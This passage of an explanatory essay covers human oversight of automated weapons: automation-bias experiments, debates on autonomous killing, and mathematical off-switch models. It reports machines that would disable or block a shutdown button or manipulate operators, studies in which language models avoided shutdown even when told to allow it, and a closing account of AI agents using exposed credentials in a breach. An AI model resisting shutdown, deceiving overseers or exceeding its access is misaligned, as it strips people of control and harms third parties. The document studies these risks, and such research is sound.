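Independent evidence can help a reviewer catch more faults without rejecting more good recommendations, which an order to be sceptical cannot do. Suppose he gets a second source of information that is as good as the first and whose errors are unrelated to the first's. Combining the two raises his sensitivity by a factor of 1.41, from 1.80 to 2.55. If he still rejects only 20 good recommendations, he catches about 7 faults instead of 4. He catches about 5 if the sources' errors are half correlated, and still 4 if the second source only repeats the first.

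The experiments had similar results, though none of those described here directly compares reviewers with and without a second source. People mostly resisted bad advice when they could check a picture and mostly gave in otherwise. Dissanayake's participants who missed hidden errors often ran generic checks that could not expose them.

Participants who fixed the hidden error spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 for those who missed it. Extra time probably helped, but these figures exaggerate its effect because repairing the error also took time. The successful participants also spent 62 per cent of their time without typing, against 43 per cent for the others, which is consistent with stopping to read and think. Parasuraman and colleagues' result suggests that assigning a supervisor no other task would also give him more time. Captain Rogers of USS Vincennes, by contrast,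 was fighting gunboats while he assessed the airliner.

Telling people how reliable a machine is has had mixed results. Holbrook's robot said it was fallible, but most participants still deferred to it. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and describing it as extensively tested made people less than 2 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice. The cadets paid more attention and changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description gave no information about whether to believe the advice.

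A display of uncertainty can therefore increase sensitivity only if it shows more uncertainty when the machine is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two AI systems that illustrate the possible benefit. They had nearly the same accuracy, but to reach a given reliability, people had to review 39 per cent of the first system's work and 30 per cent of the second's. A likely explanation is that the second system gave better signs of which answers were doubtful.

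Practice with planted faults looks promising, provided that people learn the results. Dissanayake's participants fixed 28 per cent of the hidden errors in their first three tasks. After seeing how their programs had performed, they fixed 51 per cent. The study had no comparison group that continued without seeing results, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the tasks. The participants may also have become more suspicious in general, which would delay a programmer by a few minutes but could lead to an air-defence crew losing its base.

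The smaller comparison in that experiment suggests that one uneventful task is enough to undo most of the benefit. If so, crews would need planted faults regularly, not just in an annual course. Planting faults during live operations would be dangerous, as NORAD found in 1979 when a simulated attack reached its warning displays.

The supervisor could also judge first and see the machine's answer afterwards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that people agree with an AI more readily if they see its decision before forming their own. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think more deliberately reduced their overtrust in AI. A crew with 95 seconds may not have time for two judgements, but an officer reviewing the next day's targets would.

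Holding people accountable is a popular proposal, but the evidence for it is weaker. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, and the warning had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people.

### From the laboratory to combat

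*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks and show little about how people oversee it in practice. Holbrook and colleagues say that their simulation does not resemble real military procedures. No participant in these studies was under attack, answered to a commander or had been awake all night, and nobody died when participants rejected good advice.

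Some differences between the experiments and combat probably make laboratory subjects better at noticing errors than crews would be. Two-thirds of the programs in Dissanayake's study were faulty and half of the advice about aircraft was wrong, so people soon had reason to look for mistakes. Patriot crews in Iraq could go for weeks without seeing one. In the aircraft tests, everyone also had to answer before receiving advice, whereas a Patriot operator sees the software's label first.

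Other differences favour the crews. They know their equipment, can talk to one another, and have more at stake than the cadets, whose reward was bonus points in a university course. But *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from its case studies that interface design can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

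It would therefore be wrong to apply the percentages to a weapon and say that officers will catch 39 per cent of a targeting system's errors, or follow 8 per cent of its bad advice. The more general findings are safer to apply, especially that busy people overlook the failures of a machine that usually works and that their confidence is poor evidence that they have checked it. These findings have appeared in different tasks, with students, pilots or programmers.

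Armed forces could get better figures by secretly planting wrong recommendations in exercises and counting both the wrong ones that operators miss and the correct ones they stop. But to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 40 to 60 per cent, researchers would need to give each of two groups nearly 100 wrong recommendations. If 1 recommendation in 100 was wrong, each group would have to review almost 10,000 recommendations.

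## Arguments over whether a machine may decide to kill, 2004–2026

Suppose an armed force tested its weapon thoroughly and found that in 1,000 attacks it would wrongly kill 20 civilians, while soldiers would wrongly kill 40. Some philosophers and lawyers think it would still be wrong to let the machine choose whom to kill. They have to explain why avoiding that wrong matters more than saving 20 civilians.

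*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) distinguishes three objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that robots cannot make the distinctions that the law of war requires, though better engineering might fix this. The second is that nobody would be responsible for a wrongful killing. The third is that a machine should never have power over life and death, however well it performs.

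### Arkin's argument from soldiers' failings

*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, argues that robots could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, and that even imperfect ones could reduce civilian casualties. Arkin is the best-known defender of this view. ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) quotes him alongside an Army medical finding that stressed, angry or grieving troops were more likely to admit mistreating civilians. A robot would feel no fear or anger and would not avenge a dead comrade.

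A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot to save his own life, while a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. This is the most persuasive part of the case for autonomous weapons, because it requires only that an army be willing to lose the robot, not that the robot have better judgement than a soldier. An article in IEEE Spectrum adds that robots working alongside soldiers could record and report the soldiers' own violations.

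Other parts of the case depend on more difficult abilities. Arkin gives the example of a robot pilot that sees a tank at the entrance to a cemetery where civilians have gathered. It holds its fire and later attacks another tank in a more remote place. The robot must recognise the civilians and judge that the tank is not worth the danger to them, tasks known in the law of war as distinction and proportionality. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software meant to keep a robot within such rules.

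In the *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer reporting to the United Nations, doubted that software could obey the laws of war in general. He accepted that a robot which only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might. But he thought a robot would struggle to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes, or to recognise that a soldier was surrendering. Proportionality is harder still, because a target's military value changes from one moment to the next and lawyers judge proportionality by what a reasonable commander would have done.

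The combat record so far neither confirms nor refutes Arkin's forecast. The USS Vincennes incident supports it, because the frightened crew reported that an aircraft was descending while their computer recorded a climb. But in 2003 Patriot's software, which cannot feel fear, classified two friendly jets as missiles. Neither system had to make a judgement like recognising mourners at a cemetery, so the figure of 20 deaths remains a supposition.

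Even if machines committed fewer wrongful killings than soldiers, that comparison might leave something out. Heyns pointed out that soldiers sometimes show mercy beyond what the law requires. When a soldier lets a lawful target walk home, a count of wrongful killings doesn't include the life saved, because the killing would have been legal. Heyns also feared that governments would go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. If machines halved the civilian deaths in each war but there were three times as many wars, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

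### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines break the usual connection between control and blame. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if he knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With an ordinary product, the instructions transfer control from the maker to the user. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

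A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The maker could not have predicted this, and the user gave no wrong command. Some of these machines learn by trying alternatives while in use, so occasional mistakes are unavoidable. A supervisor could not take responsibility either if the machine had better information than he did or acted too fast for him. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up such machines and would have to find new ways of assigning responsibility.

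For weapons, the philosopher Robert Sparrow drew the opposite conclusion. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for anything else. He considered three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the buyer about the weapon's limits. If it has learned from experience, they could not have predicted its choice, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.
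- The commander accepted a risk, as an artillery officer accepts that a shell may go astray. But if the machine really chose its own target, punishing him would mean punishing him for a choice he didn't control.
- The machine cannot be punished unless it can suffer in a way that people take seriously. If it could, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare a soldier's life.

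Sparrow compared such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to be blamed. He also argued that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, because killing people when nobody is answerable treats them "like vermin". In his view, the families of the dead are entitled to know who made the decision and why. An army that used these weapons would therefore either wrong the people it killed or risk punishing an officer unfairly.

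Sparrow's argument is narrower than its title, "Killer Robots", suggests. He thought the autonomous weapons of his time raised no new problem of responsibility, since commanders could answer for them as they did for artillery. He saw a gap in responsibility only when a machine is so independent that its choices no longer belong to the people who sent it. Heyns wrote that autonomy in a weapon is nothing like free will. If he is right, the bombing of surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example is a failure, and somebody took the risk that it would happen. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the same journal, rejects Sparrow's argument and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle.

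The most common reply is that releasing an unpredictable weapon is itself a choice, for which commanders and designers can be held responsible. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but he is to blame because he chose to drink before driving. Matthias anticipated part of this reply, arguing that knowing how often a machine performs well does not settle who is responsible, because it does not rule out a particular error.

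An artillery officer who knows that 2 in 100 shells land outside the target area can be blamed for firing when there is a school next to it, even though he could not predict which shell would stray. A commander who knows his machine's error rate is in the same position. He may have no reliable rate if the machine has kept learning since its tests or if he sends it somewhere unlike the test range, but he can then be blamed for using a weapon he knew he did not understand.

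That leaves cases in which everyone took reasonable care and the machine still killed the wrong people. Sparrow accepted that wars already include accidents for which nobody is at fault. He objected to a weapon that would make such cases typical. Whether a weapon would do that depends on how well its makers and users can test and limit it.

Legal responsibility is harder to assign than the moral reply suggests. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known about it beforehand and did nothing, or if he failed to punish it afterwards. Heyns doubted that commanders would understand complex software well enough to be liable under this rule. Suing the manufacturer would also be difficult, because many people build the parts, perhaps none of them understands how the parts interact, and the victims would usually be in another country. He suggested that armed forces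 could name the responsible person in advance, record every attack and review the recordings.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The families of dead soldiers would have someone to hold to account, and a general whose career depended on the weapon would have good reason to insist on testing it. A general who volunteered would also have less cause to complain of unfairness than a junior officer ordered to use the weapon, although volunteering would not give him any more control over it.

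### The dignity argument

Heyns's more basic objection was that a human being should make the decision to use lethal force and bear the moral cost of each life lost. He argued that machines lack "morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death. This objection applies to killing enemy fighters as well as civilians, and it would remain even if somebody was answerable and the machine saved lives. If delegation is inherently wrong, he wrote, no level of technical performance can justify it. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* makes a related objection, that fully autonomous weapons would undermine human dignity.

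The obvious reply is that shells and mines don't weigh lives either. Sparrow later argued that autonomous weapons fail to express respect for enemy combatants. *Robots and Respect* (2016) responds that the supposed difference between these weapons and accepted ones is illusory and so cannot support a moral distinction.

Mines are a poor example for this reply, because many people object to them too. Heyns said that the lack of a human decision was among the reasons for banning landmines, and Sparrow thought that mines are immoral partly because nobody decides who will die. Artillery is a better example, because a gunner who shells a wood may never see the men in it and makes no judgement about any of them individually.

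Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that an officer who shells a wood at least chose that place and time. That differs from releasing a weapon to search a whole province for a week, but a commander could also release an autonomous weapon over one wood for ten minutes. If ten armed men and a woodcutter are there, a shell may kill all eleven, while a good autonomous weapon might spare the woodcutter. It is hard to see why killing the armed men with the autonomous weapon shows them less respect than killing them with the shell. So defenders of the argument must either condemn much ordinary artillery fire or permit autonomous weapons that commanders confine as tightly.

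Heyns made this problem worse by qualifying his position. He wanted a moment of human deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible", which suggests that its absence is sometimes acceptable. He also argued that the leaders who had taken the main decisions in the World Wars went on to found the United Nations, and that insisting on human responsibility had helped to prevent another global war. That may be so, but fear of nuclear weapons is another explanation. Heyns's argument is also about consequences, so someone would have to weigh it against the 20 lives in the example.

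The dignity argument is most convincing when an officer has an hour and a clear picture of the target, because leaving the decision to a machine then only saves him some trouble and removes any chance of mercy. It is least convincing when a soldier would have to decide in seconds and would make more mistakes than the machine. A civilian who might be killed by mistake also has dignity, and would probably prefer the weapon that is less likely to kill him.

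### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats responded to these worries by demanding "meaningful human control" over weapons, but they disagreed about what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed two necessary conditions for such control. They adapted a theory in which people's responsibility for their actions depends on whether their way of deciding responds to reasons and is really their own.

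The first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If either changed, its behaviour should change too. The philosophers illustrate this with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but researchers found that it relied on the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

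The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold him responsible for those effects.

A hypothetical automated gun guards a supply depot beside a road. It learned to recognise attackers from recordings in which they always drove without headlights. When it labels a vehicle hostile, a red square appears on a sergeant's screen, and the gun fires ten seconds later unless he presses a veto button. His instructors told him that 99 per cent of its hostile labels are correct. One night a family flees past the depot in a car with broken headlights. The sergeant sees a red square and does nothing, and the gun kills them.

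| Vehicle | What the sergeant sees | What the gun does |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without headlights | Red square | Fires, correctly |
| Family without headlights | Red square | Fires, wrongly |
| Attackers with headlights | No square | Holds fire, wrongly |
| Family with headlights | No square | Holds fire, correctly |

The gun fails the tracking condition because its behaviour depends on the headlights and not on who is in the car. If the commander decided to let all civilian vehicles through during an evacuation, the gun would still fire at those without lights. The philosophers count human operators as part of the system, so a sergeant might correct this if he could tell the family from the attackers. He sees the same red square for both, so his decision cannot depend on who is in the car either.

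The tracing condition fails for another reason. Suppose the engineers knew about the headlights and mentioned them in a test report, but assumed the commander would decide where the gun was safe to use. The commander accepted responsibility for the gun, but never saw the report and overestimated what the gun could do. The sergeant knew even less. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who don't.

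If the commander had read the report, the tracing condition would be met, and he would be to blame if he still used the gun on an open road. He could meet the tracking condition by closing the road to civilians at night, much as separate lanes can keep self-driving cars away from cyclists. Or he could give the sergeant a camera that showed who was in each vehicle, and enough time to look.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every attack. The philosopher Peter Asaro insists on a human decision shortly before each attack, while Roorda thinks control can be preserved if commanders follow NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control from a distance, but they object that a procedure requiring commanders to understand a weapon doesn't ensure that they do.

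Their account doesn't settle how reliably a system must respond, or whose reasons count when people disagree. It also implies that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it. They accept this result because control is meant to establish whose act a killing was, not whether it was right.

The account therefore doesn't settle whether to prefer a machine that kills 20 civilians to soldiers who kill 40. But a failure of tracking is a good reason to distrust the figure of 20. The gun by the depot could be right 99 per cent of the time because few families drive past without headlights, and that record would be no guide to its accuracy during an evacuation, when many more might.

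### Blame placed on operators

After the shooting, an inquiry could truthfully report that a trained operator had ten seconds to stop the gun and did not. The veto button did not protect the family, but it meant that the operator could be blamed. Without the button, the inquiry would have had to start with the commander and the engineers.

Suppose a sergeant supervises an automated gun that labels 2,000 vehicles hostile, 20 of them wrongly. He cannot tell which labels are wrong, so being more suspicious would not help him choose which attacks to stop. If he vetoes 5 per cent of the attacks at random, he can expect to stop one wrongful attack and 99 correct ones. Heyns warned that a supervisor is in effect out of the loop if he cannot get the information behind a machine's decisions or if the machine acts too fast.

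Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gave this problem its name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society institute, argued that a person with little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for what it does, which protects the system's reputation. According to a column in The Observer, her examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber test car.

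Wiener worried that the person who pressed the button would blame the machine, but the machine's owners can also blame that person. After the same accident, the operator may say that he trusted the system, while its owners say that he was there to check it. The owners usually have more influence over the inquiry and control the technical records.

Not every blamed operator is a moral crumple zone. The air-defence adviser on USS Vincennes could have read the airliner's true altitude on his own console, and the captain of USS Gettysburg could have discovered that his identification equipment was broken. A veto can also be useful if the person has a way to check the machine's advice. The West Point cadets, for example, mostly resisted an AI's wrong advice when they could see the aircraft clearly.

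Whether the sergeant deserves blame therefore depends on what he could have found out, including before his shift. Van den Hoven argues that operators have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips that check and later cannot prevent a collision may be responsible for it. But the pilot relies on engineers and inspectors for much of what he knows. If they have made the check impossible or unreasonably difficult, the responsibility moves back to them.

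The sergeant could have asked how the gun recognised attackers. If his instructors had told him about the headlights and he had ignored the information, he would share the blame. If they had only repeated the figure of 99 per cent, he would have had no more reason to press the button than before. To tell these cases apart, an inquiry would need a record of what his screen showed, what his instructors told him and whether he used the veto.

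## Mathematical models of the off-switch, 2015–2026

The sergeant guarding the depot could at least assume that the gun would stop if he pressed the veto button. Since the mid-2010s, AI safety researchers have used mathematical models to study machines that might not stop when told to, because stopping would keep them from reaching their goals. Most weapons are not like this, but some of these models also show how useful a supervisor is when he makes mistakes or sees less than the machine does, which applies to any weapon that a person can stop.

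### Why a machine might resist shutdown

The modern argument that a machine might resist being switched off does not require the machine to have a will, so it is compatible with Arthur Samuel's view that machines have none. Suppose a program always chooses the action with the highest expected score, and it controls a robot that scores points for fetching coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee while it is switched off. If one of the available actions disables the off-switch and makes the coffee more likely to arrive, the program will choose it, although nobody told it to protect the robot. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In such models, a machine "prefers" an outcome if its program calculates a higher score for it.

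In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the term "corrigible" for a machine that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' control when it modifies itself or builds other machines.

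One obvious approach is to award the machine points for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues showed that it is hard to choose the right number of points. In an invented example, a machine expects 10 points from its task, and there is an even chance that its programmers will press the button. The machine can give up 1 point to block the button or to trick the programmers into pressing it.

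| Points for shutting down | Expected score if it leaves the button alone | If it blocks the button | If it tricks people into pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9 | 15 |

A machine that gets 10 points for carrying on will block its off button if shutting down is worth only 4. If shutting down is worth 16, it will try to get people to press the button, perhaps by doing something harmful to alarm them. If shutting down is also worth 10, the machine is indifferent, so it will leave the button alone but will also have no reason to repair it.

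Soares and colleagues argued that if programmers added penalties for deception and for blocking the button, the machine would search for kinds of manipulation that the penalties didn't cover. They compared the penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread. They knew of no design that met all their requirements.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed making the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it treats a person's decision to stop it as evidence that its action would have been bad.

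Let *U* be the benefit to a person of some action that the machine could take, with a negative number for harm. The person knows *U*, while the machine has only probabilities for its possible values. It has three moves:

- It can act at once and bypass the off-switch. On average this is worth E[*U*], the expected value of *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person allows the action if *U* is positive and otherwise switches the machine off, so the result is whichever is larger, *U* or 0. On average this is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

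For any value of *U*, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0. The same holds on average, so E[max(*U*, 0)] is at least max(E[*U*], 0). Waiting is therefore never worse than the better of the other two moves, and it is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses an example of Russell's in which a digital assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. The assistant estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that she will agree, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average, 8 more than booking without asking, because Alice refuses the bookings that would harm her.

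If the assistant is more confident, and its estimate runs from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The assistant still gains by asking, but only by 0.5.

The proof is short because the assumptions do most of the work:

- The machine's goal is the person's benefit. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls getting a machine to pursue that goal a difficult open problem in itself.
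- The person knows *U* and decides accordingly. If his decision had nothing to do with *U*, waiting for him would be like waiting to see whether lightning struck the machine, and could never beat the better of the other two moves.
- The machine receives his answer correctly. If the confident assistant mistook yes for no, and no for yes, more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, it would do better to book without asking.
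- Waiting costs nothing.
- The machine cannot get the same information elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that it might otherwise disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from this that a machine's deference depends on its other sources of information as well as on how uncertain it is.
- The machine maximises expected benefit and is certain to revise its probabilities correctly. Neth doubts that real machines will do either reliably, since the exact calculations are often intractable. A machine designed to give extra weight to the worst case might even avoid asking, because the answer could mislead it.

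Designers also cannot solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that waiting for a person to decide can be the wrong choice if that person is likely to decide badly. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off-switch.

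A simple formula shows how accurate a human supervisor has to be. Suppose a machine's proposed action is good with probability *p*. A good action is worth *G*, and a bad one causes a loss of *L*. The supervisor stops bad actions at rate *r*, so he misses them at rate 1 − *r*, and he wrongly stops good actions at rate *f*.

Without him, the machine is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. With him, a share 1 − *f* of the good actions and 1 − *r* of the bad ones go ahead, so it is worth *p*(1 − *f*)*G* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*L*. The difference is what oversight adds:

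(1 − *p*)*Lr* − *pGf*

This is the harm he prevents minus the benefit he gives up. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives an equivalent result for any probabilities of human error. Its main theorem has a wrong subscript, but the proof gives the right formula.

Suppose the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, a good action is worth 10, and a bad one is worth −100. Unsupervised, the machine is worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 per action on average. A good supervisor, who stops 80 per cent of bad actions and 5 per cent of good ones, adds 4 − 0.475 = 3.525 and raises the total to about 8.0. A poor one, who stops 20 per cent of bad actions and 30 per cent of good ones, changes it by 1 − 2.85 = −1.85 and lowers the total to 2.65. The table also covers the case where a bad action is worth −300.

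| Cost of a bad action | Machine left off | Unsupervised | Good supervisor | Poor supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.65 |
| 300 | 0 | −5.5 | 6.0 | −5.35 |

At a cost of 300, the good supervisor makes the machine worth using. The poor supervisor improves it slightly, but leaving it off is still far better. An army that checked only whether oversight helped might therefore use a weapon it should have left off.

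Oversight adds value only if *r*/*f*, the rate at which the supervisor stops bad actions divided by the rate at which he stops good ones, exceeds *pG*/((1 − *p*)*L*). Here *p* is the probability that the machine is right, *G* is the gain from a good action and *L* is the loss from a bad one. When *L* is 100, the ratio must exceed 1.9. The good supervisor's ratio is 16 and the poor one's is 0.67. If the machine improves until it is right 99.5 per cent of the time, the required ratio rises to 19.9, and even the good supervisor does slightly more harm than good. With the same machine but a loss of 1,000, he again does more good than harm, adding about 3.5. The calculation assumes that the supervisor's error rates stay the same as the machine improves, but the experiments on supervising automation suggest that people may become less attentive.

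Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model of human error, in which the supervisor makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. He allows an action of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where β measures how error-prone he is. If β is 10, he stops an action worth 10 about 27 per cent of the time, but allows one worth −100 only about once in 22,000 times.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) likewise consider a person who confuses two options only if they are close in value. They criticise Wängberg and colleagues for representing an irrational person as someone who tries to do as badly as possible. That representation is odd, but it does not affect the formula above, which uses only how often the person errs.

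A model in which people rarely make large mistakes is too optimistic for weapons. Despite the high stakes, the officers on USS Vincennes shot down an airliner because they thought it was a fighter. A crew's mistakes depend on what its members believe about the target, so *r* and *f* have to come from tests with realistic displays.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to apply limited human oversight. By the formula, the good supervisor adds 31.7 by checking an action that is 60 per cent likely to be right, but only about 0.3 by checking one that is 99 per cent likely to be right. The supervisor should therefore focus on the doubtful cases, provided that the machine estimates its own uncertainty accurately.

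### When the person and the machine see different things

In the original game, the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In this version, the person and the machine still have the same goal, but each sees only part of the situation.

Their main example is a computer assistant that has obtained some code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code is of the old type, made for 1.0, or the new type, made for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

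| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best response is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. This averages 1 over the four combinations of code and version. The assistant's best policy is to run old code without asking, since the worst result is a loss of 1, and to ask only about new code. This policy raises the average to 7/4 but bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time.

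If the assistant asks only about new code, the user can also infer the type of code from whether the assistant waits. If the assistant could tell her the type, she could make the right choice in all four cases. The average would rise to 2, and the assistant could always wait.

Garber and colleagues proved more generally that if one side's information adds nothing to what the other side knows, the better-informed side can make every decision. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a user who sees only the first digit of the version number gets the best average payoff, 1, if the assistant always waits. If she sees the full number, the best average rises to 4/3, but the assistant achieves it by running one type of code without asking. Letting the machine send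 a slightly richer set of messages can have the same effect, and in some games one extra message changes the best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

These proofs show that such cases exist, but not that they are common, and Garber and colleagues leave open whether they arise naturally. The policy with the highest average is best only if the numbers include everything people care about. Someone who thinks a human should make every decision to kill would not accept that a policy averaging 7/4 is better than one averaging 1.

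### Other ways to make a machine accept shutdown

If a machine's uncertainty about what people want does not guarantee that it will defer to them, designers need another way to make it allow shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from Garber and colleagues' game but gives the machine several separate goals in a fixed order, with safety ahead of performance, instead of relying on that uncertainty.

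Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions how difficult the problem is. He examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about a machine that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Under six assumptions, the machine will interfere with the button whenever it prefers one outcome to the other. The most important assumption is that the machine compares only the results and is indifferent to interference as such.

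Thorstad replies that a request to stop changes the comparison. His dog would prefer to eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when told to. A machine that gives weight to human preferences might do the same, and it should also treat an urgent request as evidence that carrying on is dangerous. This reasoning is close to that of the off-switch game and depends on the same assumption, that the machine already gives weight to what people want. Thorstad thinks that those who expect a catastrophe should have to show that the machine won't respond this way.

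He also argues that some remedies reduce performance. Thornley and others have trained simple programs to be neutral about how long they run. These programs collect coins in a small grid and can press a button that delays their shutdown. A neutral program tries to collect as many coins as it can in whatever time it has, but chooses at random whether to extend that time. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100, an ordinary program collects 100 and a neutral one averages about 50. That loss is worth accepting only if resistance to shutdown is a real danger.

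### Which parts apply to weapons

Soares and colleagues noted that it is easy to program a simple machine to stop when someone presses a button. The problem begins when a machine can consider actions such as disabling the shutdown code or manipulating its operators. Patriot and similar weapons follow fixed rules, so this problem does not arise for them. None of Patriot's known failures involved resistance to its crew.

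The off-switch problem could arise if armed forces gave control of weapons to AI agents built on language models. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved mathematics problems and then learned that requesting another problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable, all released in 2025, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When instructed to allow shutdown, two of them avoided it in only 0 and 2 per cent of trials, but the third, Grok 4, still did so in 72 per cent. In another test, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. Thorstad rightly says that low-stakes puzzles are weak evidence of catastrophic resistance, but the results are still a good reason to test how an agent responds to a stop command before putting it in charge of a weapon.

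For present weapons, the commander chooses among the three moves in the off-switch game. Putting a Patriot battery in automatic mode corresponds to acting at once, semi-automatic mode corresponds to waiting, and leaving the battery off is the third move. The comparison then depends on the operator's errors and the losses from delay, and no longer on the machine's goals or beliefs. If waiting for the good supervisor's approval lets missiles through and so loses more than the 3.5 that he adds, automatic mode is better.

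The original game also gives the person unlimited time to decide. Suppose the good supervisor decides in time in only 11 per cent of cases. If he is on the loop, his decisions, right or wrong, usually come too late, and he adds only about 0.4. If he is in the loop, his delay blocks most attacks, good and bad.

| Cost of a bad action | Slow supervisor on the loop | Slow supervisor in the loop |
|---|---|---|
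| 100 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| 300 | −4.2 | 0.7 |

If a wrongful attack counts as a loss of 100, the weapon should fire unless the supervisor objects, but at a loss of 300 it should wait for his decision. A supervisor's slowness matters mainly because of what the weapon does while he decides.

Garber and colleagues' result about information applies even to a weapon with no goals. A combat system may have an aircraft's exact height and speed, while an officer knows that a friendly jet is due back. Neither has enough information to decide alone. In the model, the best remedy is for the machine to share all its information, but a person can absorb only a limited amount in 20 seconds, so designers have to choose what to show.

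*Corrigibility Transformation* cites a definition by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt under which a machine must shut down on request without causing harm, and must also keep a person informed enough to make the request when it would help. The second requirement formalizes Wiener's objection to relying on the off-switch. Most weapons that an operator can still stop will obey the command, but they may not show him that he should give it.

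In July 2026, OpenAI did not identify its own AI agents as the likely source of an attack on another company until days after the attack had ended. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) dates the last logged activity to 13 July, and The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

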